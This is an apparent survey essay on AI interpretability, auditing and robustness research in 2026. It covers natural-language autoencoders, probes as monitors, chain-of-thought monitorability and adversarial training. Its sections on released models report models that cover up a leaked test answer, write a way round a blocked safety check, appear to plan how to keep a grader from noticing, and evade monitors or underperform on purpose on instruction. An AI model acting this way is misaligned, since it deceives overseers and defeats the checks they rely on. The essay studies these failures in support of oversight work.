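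*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles are hard to evaluate because, like other verbalisers, they may reconstruct the input and answer from that. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word does not appear in the prompt. A question such as "Is the model being deceptive?" does not avoid it, since an oracle that had recovered a suspicious conversation could guess yes. Scores also depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rephrasings moved the scores up or down by about 10 points.

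### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few hundred words of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, start from copies of the model they want to study and train them as follows:

1. They run the original model on some text and record its activation *h* at one layer and token.
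2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word and writes an explanation.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a guess, *ĥ*.
4. They score the explanation by the squared distance |*h* − *ĥ*|². Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that lead to small distances, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance further.

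Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first train both on another Claude model's summaries of texts. After that, the rebuilt activations account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and the main training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

An explanation can score well without being true. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, one for Korean royal history and one for formal prose, and *h* is (0.9, 0.4). The explanation "a formal passage about Korean royal history" might lead the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.4), a squared error of 0.01. "A formal passage about King Jungjong" might lead it to (0.85, 0.4), an error of 0.0025. The second explanation scores better even if the text never mentions Jungjong, because naming a king conveys the theme efficiently. The researchers saw this kind of error in practice when an explanation of a passage on Korean records named a source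 that wasn't in the text. They also deleted false claims from explanations and found that those related to the text's subject had helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, though true claims helped most.

The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can also produce false claims by reasoning from a hint in the activation to a conclusion that the original model never reached. The summaries used at the start may add to this, since their prompt asked Claude to describe what a model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. They may also be why some explanations read like a train of thought. A claim about the model's motives can't be checked against the text, as a quotation can.

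*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well explanations can be used to pick out the correct account of an activation. The correct account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons with fluent accounts that got one, two or four claims wrong, where chance is 50. The explanations therefore hold plenty of information about which activation they describe, but are a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this to the training objective, which rewards claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction, so a larger model would not remove the problem.

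*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the method with intervention, the field's usual check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did try intervention, using the carrot couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation and steered Claude Opus 4.6 by the difference between the two reconstructions. This worked about half the time, which shows that the explanation contained something the model used, but not that every sentence in it was right.

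Longer training doesn't reliably make the explanations more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased. That paper proposes rewarding explanations for narrowing the range of activations they could describe, rather than for matching a single activation, and reports that this curbed the increase on three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with other changes but found that extended training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

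### The old game with the new tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents playing the Marks game. To win, an agent had to find that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is the clearest case so far of a tool that reads a model's internals uncovering a hidden objective without help from the training data, though agents using it still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

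Two details of the set-up weaken the result. The researchers trained the tool just before the model's midpoint because earlier work on this model had located a relevant feature there. When they trained it two-thirds of the way through, as they did for other models, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held information from the Oxford documents. The phrase "reward model biases" could have come from that information rather than from the activation being explained, even though it was true of the model.

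### From planted faults to natural ones

The detection rates are evidence about natural faults only if those are about as easy to find as planted ones, and they may be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that retraining a model on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its representations. A fault that built up over months of ordinary training could be spread more widely. Casper and colleagues raised the same concern about image classifiers, where planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

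The testers also know that there is something to find. An AuditBench agent can submit nine wrong guesses and still succeed, while in a real investigation each false lead takes up someone's time. Another of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to read. In 2026 Anthropic designed a blind game that also counts false alarms. An auditor gets five models, three that sabotage work and two that are harmless, and has to say which are which. This design is better, but two harmless models allow only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, and the researchers did not train the sabotaging models to hide.

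A third problem is that some tools were tested on the same cases used to tune them. The 2025 agents' developers admit that they used the Marks game for both. The AuditBench team developed its tools on 12 of the models, and one of its showcase results comes from that set. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 attempts to 8. Activation oracles reached 14 on the same model, and two of the chat-based tools reached 15.

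The usual reply is to make the planted faults harder to find. In their open replication of the Marks game, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model against an automated interrogator until it almost stopped confessing, and both questioning tricks that had worked on the original then failed. A sparse autoencoder that had never seen the invented documents still had a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. This is only weak evidence for reading internals, because the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and nobody tested whether an auditor could have found the objective from it. AuditBench did test whether auditors could find planted faults with tools that read internals, and harsher concealment training made those tools less effective than plain chat. Such training makes the tests harder, but it covers only the forms of concealment that the researchers thought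 to train.

Natural faults could also be easier to find than planted ones. Nobody trained the flattering version of GPT-4o to hide its flattery, and ordinary users noticed it. So the share of planted faults a tool finds isn't a safe upper or lower limit on the share of natural faults it would find. Tests on planted faults are more useful for ruling tools out. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a follow-up to the work of Casper and colleagues, calls tests on planted triggers "a basic sanity check", and a tool that can't find a planted fault needs other evidence in its favour.

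Researchers could narrow the gap between planted and natural faults by causing faults without choosing them. They might train 50 models with reward models that have ordinary, unplanned defects, and 50 with those defects corrected, then give all 100 to auditors at another organisation who don't know how many are faulty. The auditors would submit their findings before anyone had listed the faults. This would cost far more than retraining one model 56 times, and the final list of faults would still be incomplete. But it would show whether tools that do well on planted faults also do well on unplanned ones.

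## Use on released models

Developers have also used interpretability on models they were preparing to release. Nobody planted a fault in these models, so developers have no known answers to check their results against. Most of what outsiders know comes from system cards, the reports AI companies publish with a new model describing its abilities and safety tests.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

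Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an early attempt to audit a leading model through its internals. As training went on, the model wrote more and more often during ordinary testing that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely go on to misbehave. Testers could discard those runs, but that would work only if the model always wrote down its suspicion. Anthropic wanted to know whether unwritten suspicion could also improve the model's behaviour.

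The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the finished one. Features for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activation grew most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

They then picked 14 directions that might represent the suspicion. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". While the model worked through a test, they steered it away from one of these directions at every token. Their main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong.

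| Model | Harmful actions, per cent |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered along random features | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from suspicion | 0 to 9, depending on the direction |
| Sonnet 4, an earlier model | About 11 |

In more than 80 per cent of runs, the unchanged model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and all 14 directions reduced that figure. The random features are an important control because they make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have caused the harmful actions.

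In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had been leaking its company's techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, and a maintenance window gave the model a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. The unchanged model refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the "testing" direction, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also wrote no reasoning about the deletion, so the steering may instead have damaged its ability to reason about the decision.

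The effect of steering depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to a few per cent, but in a set about financial crime the rate stayed at zero. Without steering, the suspicion features predicted behaviour only slightly better than chance in 1,000 runs of an earlier version.

Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in other ways. The company found no evidence of deliberate deception and suggested that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It called for more realistic tests and recommended making audits of models' internals a standard part of testing before release.

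The evidence for the first conclusion is good. In support of the second, Anthropic points out that even the steered model did no worse than Sonnet 4, but a difference between 9 and 11 per cent on 100 scenarios could easily be chance. The research-sabotage scenarios are more convincing, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 per cent of them. None of these rates estimates behaviour in real use, because the researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the model coherent.

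### What later investigations added

Anthropic ran a similar suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. By February 2026 it had made the technique part of a 24-hour review of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In this case the research did build on earlier work, since the experiment became a routine check within five months.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also estimates how often the model represented a scenario as a test without writing that it was one. The researchers applied an activation verbaliser to the model's state just before each reply and found signs of test awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of replies. Unspoken awareness appeared in about 29 per cent of conversations and in a majority of investigations, each of which could contain dozens of conversations. The investigation figure was that high partly because some investigations ended with open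 talk about testing.

As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from coding work inside Anthropic and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in only seven. So the verbaliser doesn't report such awareness everywhere, although ordinary coding is very different from a staged emergency. A probe they built to detect the same thing agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The 29 per cent is a rough estimate because there was no independent way to check which was right.

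The researchers also studied real misbehaviour by early versions of the model. In one case, the instructions prohibited reading certain database records because they contained the answer. The model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak, and chose a margin of error that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which is evidence that the leak was accidental. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active afterwards. These findings add useful detail, but the cover-up was already evident from the model's written reasoning.

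In another case, a safety check blocked a command and the model wrote a way round it. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote, though the text did not mention concealment. But the verbaliser's output indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic takes the two results together to mean that the model represented the workaround as getting past a check but not as wrong. That is possible, but the tools' results could also have been inaccurate.

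Steering experiments showed that a feature's label can mislead engineers about the effect of changing that feature. In one session, an early version of the model had searched a running program's memory for passwords and other credentials. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code reduced this behaviour because the model refused to continue more often, but weakening the feature also reduced it because the model tried ordinary methods instead. In other sessions, steering towards calm made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration made them less likely, apparently because the model deliberated more.

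Anthropic also tried to find out how training had produced such behaviour. The researchers struggled to trace it to particular internal representations, but in some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for matching phrases. As in the comparisons with simpler methods, a basic tool worked well once people knew what to look for.

Researchers identified test awareness as a problem in 2025, but it has persisted in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness of tests into words, and that its internals indicate it recognises some reckless actions as transgressions while taking them. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

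### Effects on release decisions

The published reasons for these releases rest mainly on other evidence. Anthropic chose the safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 based on automated tests of dangerous abilities. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because capability tests showed that the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi says that the model is weaker at cyberattacks partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Anthropic could make that choice without examining the model's activations.

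Interpretability informed one internal decision at Anthropic, whether to let staff use Mythos Preview in tools with wide access to the company's systems. A team first spent 24 hours running about a dozen assessments, including an automated audit that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The team found no coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviours emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic says the team missed them because the review included too few long working sessions and because rare behaviours take many transcripts to find.

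This is a documented case of a review missing a problem in a real model, which is valuable evidence because such cases seldom become public. The whole review failed, including the ordinary tests, so the case is weak evidence about interpretability in particular. But it shows that a clean result from a short review can offer little reassurance. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic methods for safety.

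### Probes as running monitors

Companies can also examine a model's internals while customers are using it. A probe is well suited to this because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. A simple probe scores a token with one multiplication per activation, or about 5,000 if the model's running state contains 5,000 numbers. A second language model with 10 billion weights would need roughly 10 billion multiplications to process the same token.

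In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect people trying to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. They found that existing designs had trouble generalizing from short inputs to long ones. A probe that averages its scores across tokens can fail in this way. If an attack produces 20 tokens with a score of 1 and every other token scores 0, the average is 0.2 in a message of 100 tokens but 0.0002 in a document of 100,000, which is too low to reveal the attack.

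Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the alarm level, a message of 100 tokens sets off a false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a document of 100,000 tokens about 63 per cent of the time.

Kramár and colleagues designed new probes that worked on long inputs. The probes also needed varied training data to work well across other changes, such as conversations with many turns and attackers who adapt to the defence. An attack unlike anything in the training data therefore remains a risk.

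They got the best accuracy with little computation by pairing a probe with a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. For example, the probe can screen every request and the classifier can check the ones the probe flags. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks. The probe flags 90 per cent of the attacks and 2 per cent of the harmless requests, and the classifier confirms 90 per cent of the flagged attacks and 1 per cent of the false alarms.

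| Stage | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| The probe flags | 90 | 19,998 |
| The classifier confirms | 81 | About 200 |

The classifier that needs more compute checks only 2 per cent of the requests and cuts the false alarms from nearly 20,000 to about 200. But the probe and classifier together miss 19 attacks, whereas the probe alone would have missed 10. Most of the remaining alarms are still false because attacks are so rare.

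The research led to probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Their use in a product is strong evidence that reading activations can be useful. It is weaker evidence for the mechanistic branch, because a probe can flag a request without anyone understanding how the model would carry it out. Developers can also write examples of cyberattacks to train a probe on, but nobody has a comparable collection of real cases in which a model concealed an aim of its own.

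### Interpretability during training

Anthropic monitored activations while it trained Mythos Preview. The researchers chose autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and regularly sampled records of what the model had done. They flagged a record if the highest activation of any of these features was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. With 50 independent features, that rule would flag about 40 per cent of ordinary records. A Claude model therefore sorted the flagged records into groups and removed those in which, for example, Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

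One flagged record exposed a bug in the training set-up. The task required the model to delete files, but the bug had left it without the tool for doing so, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt was active while it considered doing this. Although the solution was valid, rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic sometimes corrected problems that the monitoring found, but it never used the features directly as a training signal.

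Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, claims to have reduced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by using a model's internals in training. The company has a commercial interest in promoting this method. If the claim is true, the benefit would be more direct than that of monitoring, because the research would change the model instead of only describing it.

The main objection is that training a model against a detector may teach it to evade the detector. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 cases of cheating, and developers penalise the model for each flagged case. If the model stops only the kinds of cheating that the detector flags, the flags fall to zero but 10 cases remain. If it still cheats in all 100 cases but represents cheating differently, so that the detector misses it, the flags also fall to zero. In both cases, the detector gives the same readings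 as it would if the model had stopped cheating entirely.

The danger depends on how easily people can check the result in another way. They can compare a model's factual claims with reliable sources, so they would notice if hallucinations continued after the internal signal had disappeared, but they have no such reference for a hidden aim. Developers could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checking, which would help unless both detectors had the same weakness. Steering results from Mythos Preview also indicate that a feature for dangerous actions can help the model refuse them, so training that suppresses the feature might remove a safeguard.

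### Reasoning that models write down

Chain of thought made models more transparent without any contribution from interpretability research. Developers trained models to reason in text because it improved their answers, and the text also let people read some of the reasoning. Readers can sometimes use the text to spot a plan before the model acts or to help explain a mistake afterwards. The text is far easier to use than a feature dictionary because a person or a second model can read it directly.

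The text can still be unfaithful, because much of the computation never reaches it. A model that can add two small numbers within its layers doesn't have to write down the sum. For the same reason, it can use information to reach its answer without mentioning it. Monitoring should therefore work best on problems that are too hard for the model to solve without writing out intermediate steps. As models learn to do more within their layers, fewer problems will require those written steps.

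Anthropic found some evidence that Mythos Preview does reasoning that it doesn't write down. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that the model was representing how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one episode, it appeared to be working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. The tools are imperfect, so these findings should be treated with caution. If they are right, interpretability could help detect reasoning that a monitor that only reads text would miss.

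When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the model's monitorability, meaning how well others can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought, was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform on purpose without the monitor noticing, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

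The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card calls the decrease "substantial". Forkast, a news site, reports that a score for how well the model can control its chain of thought rose from 16.1 per cent in Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. This control could be convenient for users, but it makes the chain of thought less reliable as evidence.

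OpenAI notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do more than what it tends to do. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which it takes to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

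Part of the concern is about Astra's design. It uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expect other companies to adopt the technique and extend it until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

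According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper warning that chain of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. OpenAI now says that Astra's results underline the need for auditing methods that do not rely on chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought has been one of the simple baselines that interpretability tools struggled to beat. If that baseline gets worse, the tools could become more valuable even without improving.

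### Fewer alarms or fewer faults

OpenAI also tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Flags count only the misbehaviour that a monitor detects, so Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more. For example, suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and received 80 flags, while Astra received 40. Astra could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still detecting 80 per cent of cases, or 100 times with the monitor detecting only 40 per cent. The drop in monitorability makes the second possibility harder to dismiss, although monitors can also use a model's actions, which are harder to hide than its thoughts.

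Every record of real use has this limitation. It can show that a tool is useful, as when Anthropic's activation monitoring revealed the missing deletion tool, but not what share of faults the tool misses. Missed faults that are found later, as happened after the 24-hour review, give only a minimum. Developers could estimate the rate for known kinds of misuse by secretly adding test cases to real traffic and counting how many the monitor catches. For a model's own hidden aims, they would have to plant the fault, and the estimate would have the same limits as the blind tests.

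## Robustness and safety training: what a longer record shows

Interpretability researchers have changed their measures so often that it is hard to say whether progress is slowing. The record is clearer for adversarial robustness, an older problem in AI safety, because researchers have scored networks on the same task since 2018. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gives a different answer. For example, small colour shifts that a person may not notice in a photograph of a dog can make a classifier that had labelled it correctly label it a truck.

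### Training against the worst case

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the tester may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that the network labels correctly however the tester changes them within that limit.

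Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier decides by a weighted sum in which every number has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by 8/255 moves the sum by only 0.0003, but changing all 3,072, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 0.96, which could easily reverse the decision.

The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers the network's average error on the training images. Adversarial training lowers its average error on the worst permitted version of each image:

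minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the change to the image and *L* the error. The inner step searches for the change that most increases the error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step takes about nine times as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

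Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so testers run a set of strong automatic searches and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better search might fool the network on more images.

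### From 44 to 75 per cent

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies the same searches to every network. These are some of its record holders on CIFAR-10, in percentages:

| Date | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2023 | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| April 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| June 2024 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years and by 9 points in the next four. In July 2026, the leaderboard's newest entries still dated from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). That gap doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because many researchers had moved on to language models by then.

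Robustness also lowers accuracy on unchanged images. The best ordinary networks have labelled 99.5 per cent of these images correctly since 2020, and the most robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of that difference comes from using different architectures. Bunzel compared 96 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points.

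Accuracy under attack is much lower on harder tasks. The record is 44.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, it is 62.1 per cent, even though the tester may change each pixel value by only half as much.

Most of the later gains came from more data and computing power. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, compares a network trained only on the original photographs with one trained on a mixture in which nine-tenths of the pictures came from an image generator. The first reached a robust accuracy of 56.9 per cent and the second 73.8, on a somewhat easier test than the leaderboard's. This type of network needs a lot of data, so other types would probably gain less. A larger network and five times as much training then raised the score on the leaderboard's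 own test from 71.3 to 75.0 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues set the April 2024 record partly by using computation more efficiently. They trained a network less than a third the size of an earlier record holder, using the same amount of computation, and it scored 0.9 points higher. More data and computation added another 2.1 points.

The last record needed almost no extra computation. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took a network that others had trained and removed small variations in its activations. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each group of activations, and replaced any value close to the mean with the mean itself. For example, if the mean is 2.0 and all values within 0.1 of it are replaced, changing an activation from 2.03 to 2.08 has no effect on later layers. This raised robust accuracy from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent. But removing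 small differences also removes some of the signals that automatic searches for attacks follow, so a better test could reduce this gain more easily than a gain from training.

These methods built on one another. Each later record combined adversarial training with generated images, larger networks or both, and Amini and colleagues started from the previous record holder. The techniques became more sophisticated while the gains became smaller, so the two expectations about interpretability could both come true.

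### What more computation could buy

To predict where the curve leads, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results. For perfectly realistic training images it reduces to

error = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and its data grow, but *E* stays however large they become. The fit implies that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their own record network used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth of that.

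Part of the limit is probably due to faults in the benchmark, which no defence could fix. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test comes to 90.5 per cent. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the change had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the network scored 79.5 per cent and people 96.5. Three colleagues are a very small sample, however, and the images had been altered to fool the network, not people.

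Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the rest. They generated images that a network assigned to a class with over 90 per cent confidence, and measured how many independent directions those images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in about 20. The network therefore classifies a vast number of images as cats that no person would, many of which look like random noise. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to a class is about 50 if the class fills nearly all the directions, and about 500 if it fills only a few. A small change to an image of a dog is then enough to produce one that the network classifies as a cat.

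As predicted, robust accuracy across 18 networks was higher where the classes filled fewer directions. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks were far from the human figure.

### Defences that failed later tests

The leaderboard leaves out much of the early work. Researchers proposed many defences that cleaned up an image before classifying it, or tried to detect whether it had been altered. They often reported high robust accuracy because their own searches had found few harmful changes. Other researchers then tailored searches to each defence and found many more.

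*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested over 50 defended networks in 2020 with a standard set of searches and found that many of the original papers had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, noted that small changes to the input could often reduce a network with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

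Mistakes in this kind of testing nearly always make a defence look stronger than it is, because an incomplete search can only miss failures. The leaderboard helped by replacing each team's own test with an outsider's standard test, although a standard test can also miss the weaknesses of an unusual defence.

### Proofs that no small change works

Randomized smoothing replaces the search with a proof. The network labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added to every number, and the final answer is the label that wins the most votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the winning label's share of the votes and *p*B the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image shorter than *R* can alter the winner, where

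*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The formula comes from working out the worst case. If someone moves the image by a distance *r*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. At worst, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. *R* is the distance at which the two could tie. With σ = 0.25, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1:

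*R* = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The benchmark's limit, a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers, has a length of 1.74. This guarantee covers changes of only about 1.5/255 to every number. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the researchers could claim with 99.9 per cent confidence only that *p*A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise would increase the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. The proof also shows only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct.

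Formal verification works from the network's weights instead of from votes. The neuron with weights 0.8, −0.5 and 2.0 had an activation of 0.9. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the weighted sum changes by at most 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 2.0) = 0.33, so the activation stays between 0.57 and 1.23. Software can calculate such ranges through every layer and check whether the final answer could change. But the ranges widen as the worst cases add up, a problem that also weakened the compact proofs about small transformers.

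To get an exact answer, the software must consider each uncertain neuron both as active and as inactive. For 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although a good program can rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used this approach on networks of 300 neurons each for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that the score for one piece of advice stayed within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Later tools can handle image classifiers with many thousands of neurons if the permitted change to the image is small enough.

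Language models are much larger, and there is still no formal definition of "harmful" for a proof to use.

### Why language models are harder to secure

That missing definition is central to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that security problems in machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years exposing weak defences for image classifiers. They base the argument on these contrasts:

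| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which people may judge differently |
| Permitted inputs | Small changes to a given image | Any text, and in some studies changes to the weights |
| Search for failures | Automatic searches beat people | People often beat automatic searches |
| Scoring | Count the wrong labels | Another language model judges, and can be wrong |
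| Repeating a test | Anyone can run the same network | Companies may alter the model without notice |

They see little hope for the version in the right column if a decade of work could not solve the simple version in the middle column. They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science choose narrow, formally defined problems.

One objection is that language models have an easier job than classifiers. On this view, a language model only needs to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the context, while a classifier must tell cats from dogs correctly every time. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that someone can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

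In reply to another objection, the researchers accept that newer models may be harder to misuse on average but say that the worst case has barely improved. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. A person who tries 5,000 independent wordings has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If developers halve the failure rate, ordinary misuse falls by half, but that person's chance falls only to 92 per cent.

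Evidence since the argument first appeared mostly supports it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Carlini, Tramèr and a larger group re-tested 12 defences for language models. The original papers for most of these defences reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the group got past most of them over 90 per cent of the time. Results for image classifier defences were overstated in the same way, although the evidence in both cases comes partly from the same researchers. In 2026 the four gave their paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

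That title goes too far if progress includes making harm less frequent. A company that runs a language model can use defences that the CIFAR-10 test does not allow, such as refusing to answer, screening requests with a probe and a second model, as Google does for Gemini, or blocking a user who keeps trying. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect people, but object that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system. Their evidence is therefore much stronger against claims that a defence is reliable or guaranteed than against claims that it is useful.

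### Safety training in 2026

Most failures of language models don't involve an attacker. Developers use the later rounds of training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, stay within its instructions and report honestly on its work. This training now seems to work most of the time on ordinary inputs, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record may be partly due to its awareness of being tested, and the drop in flags on GPT-6 Astra's coding work may be partly due to the model being harder to monitor.

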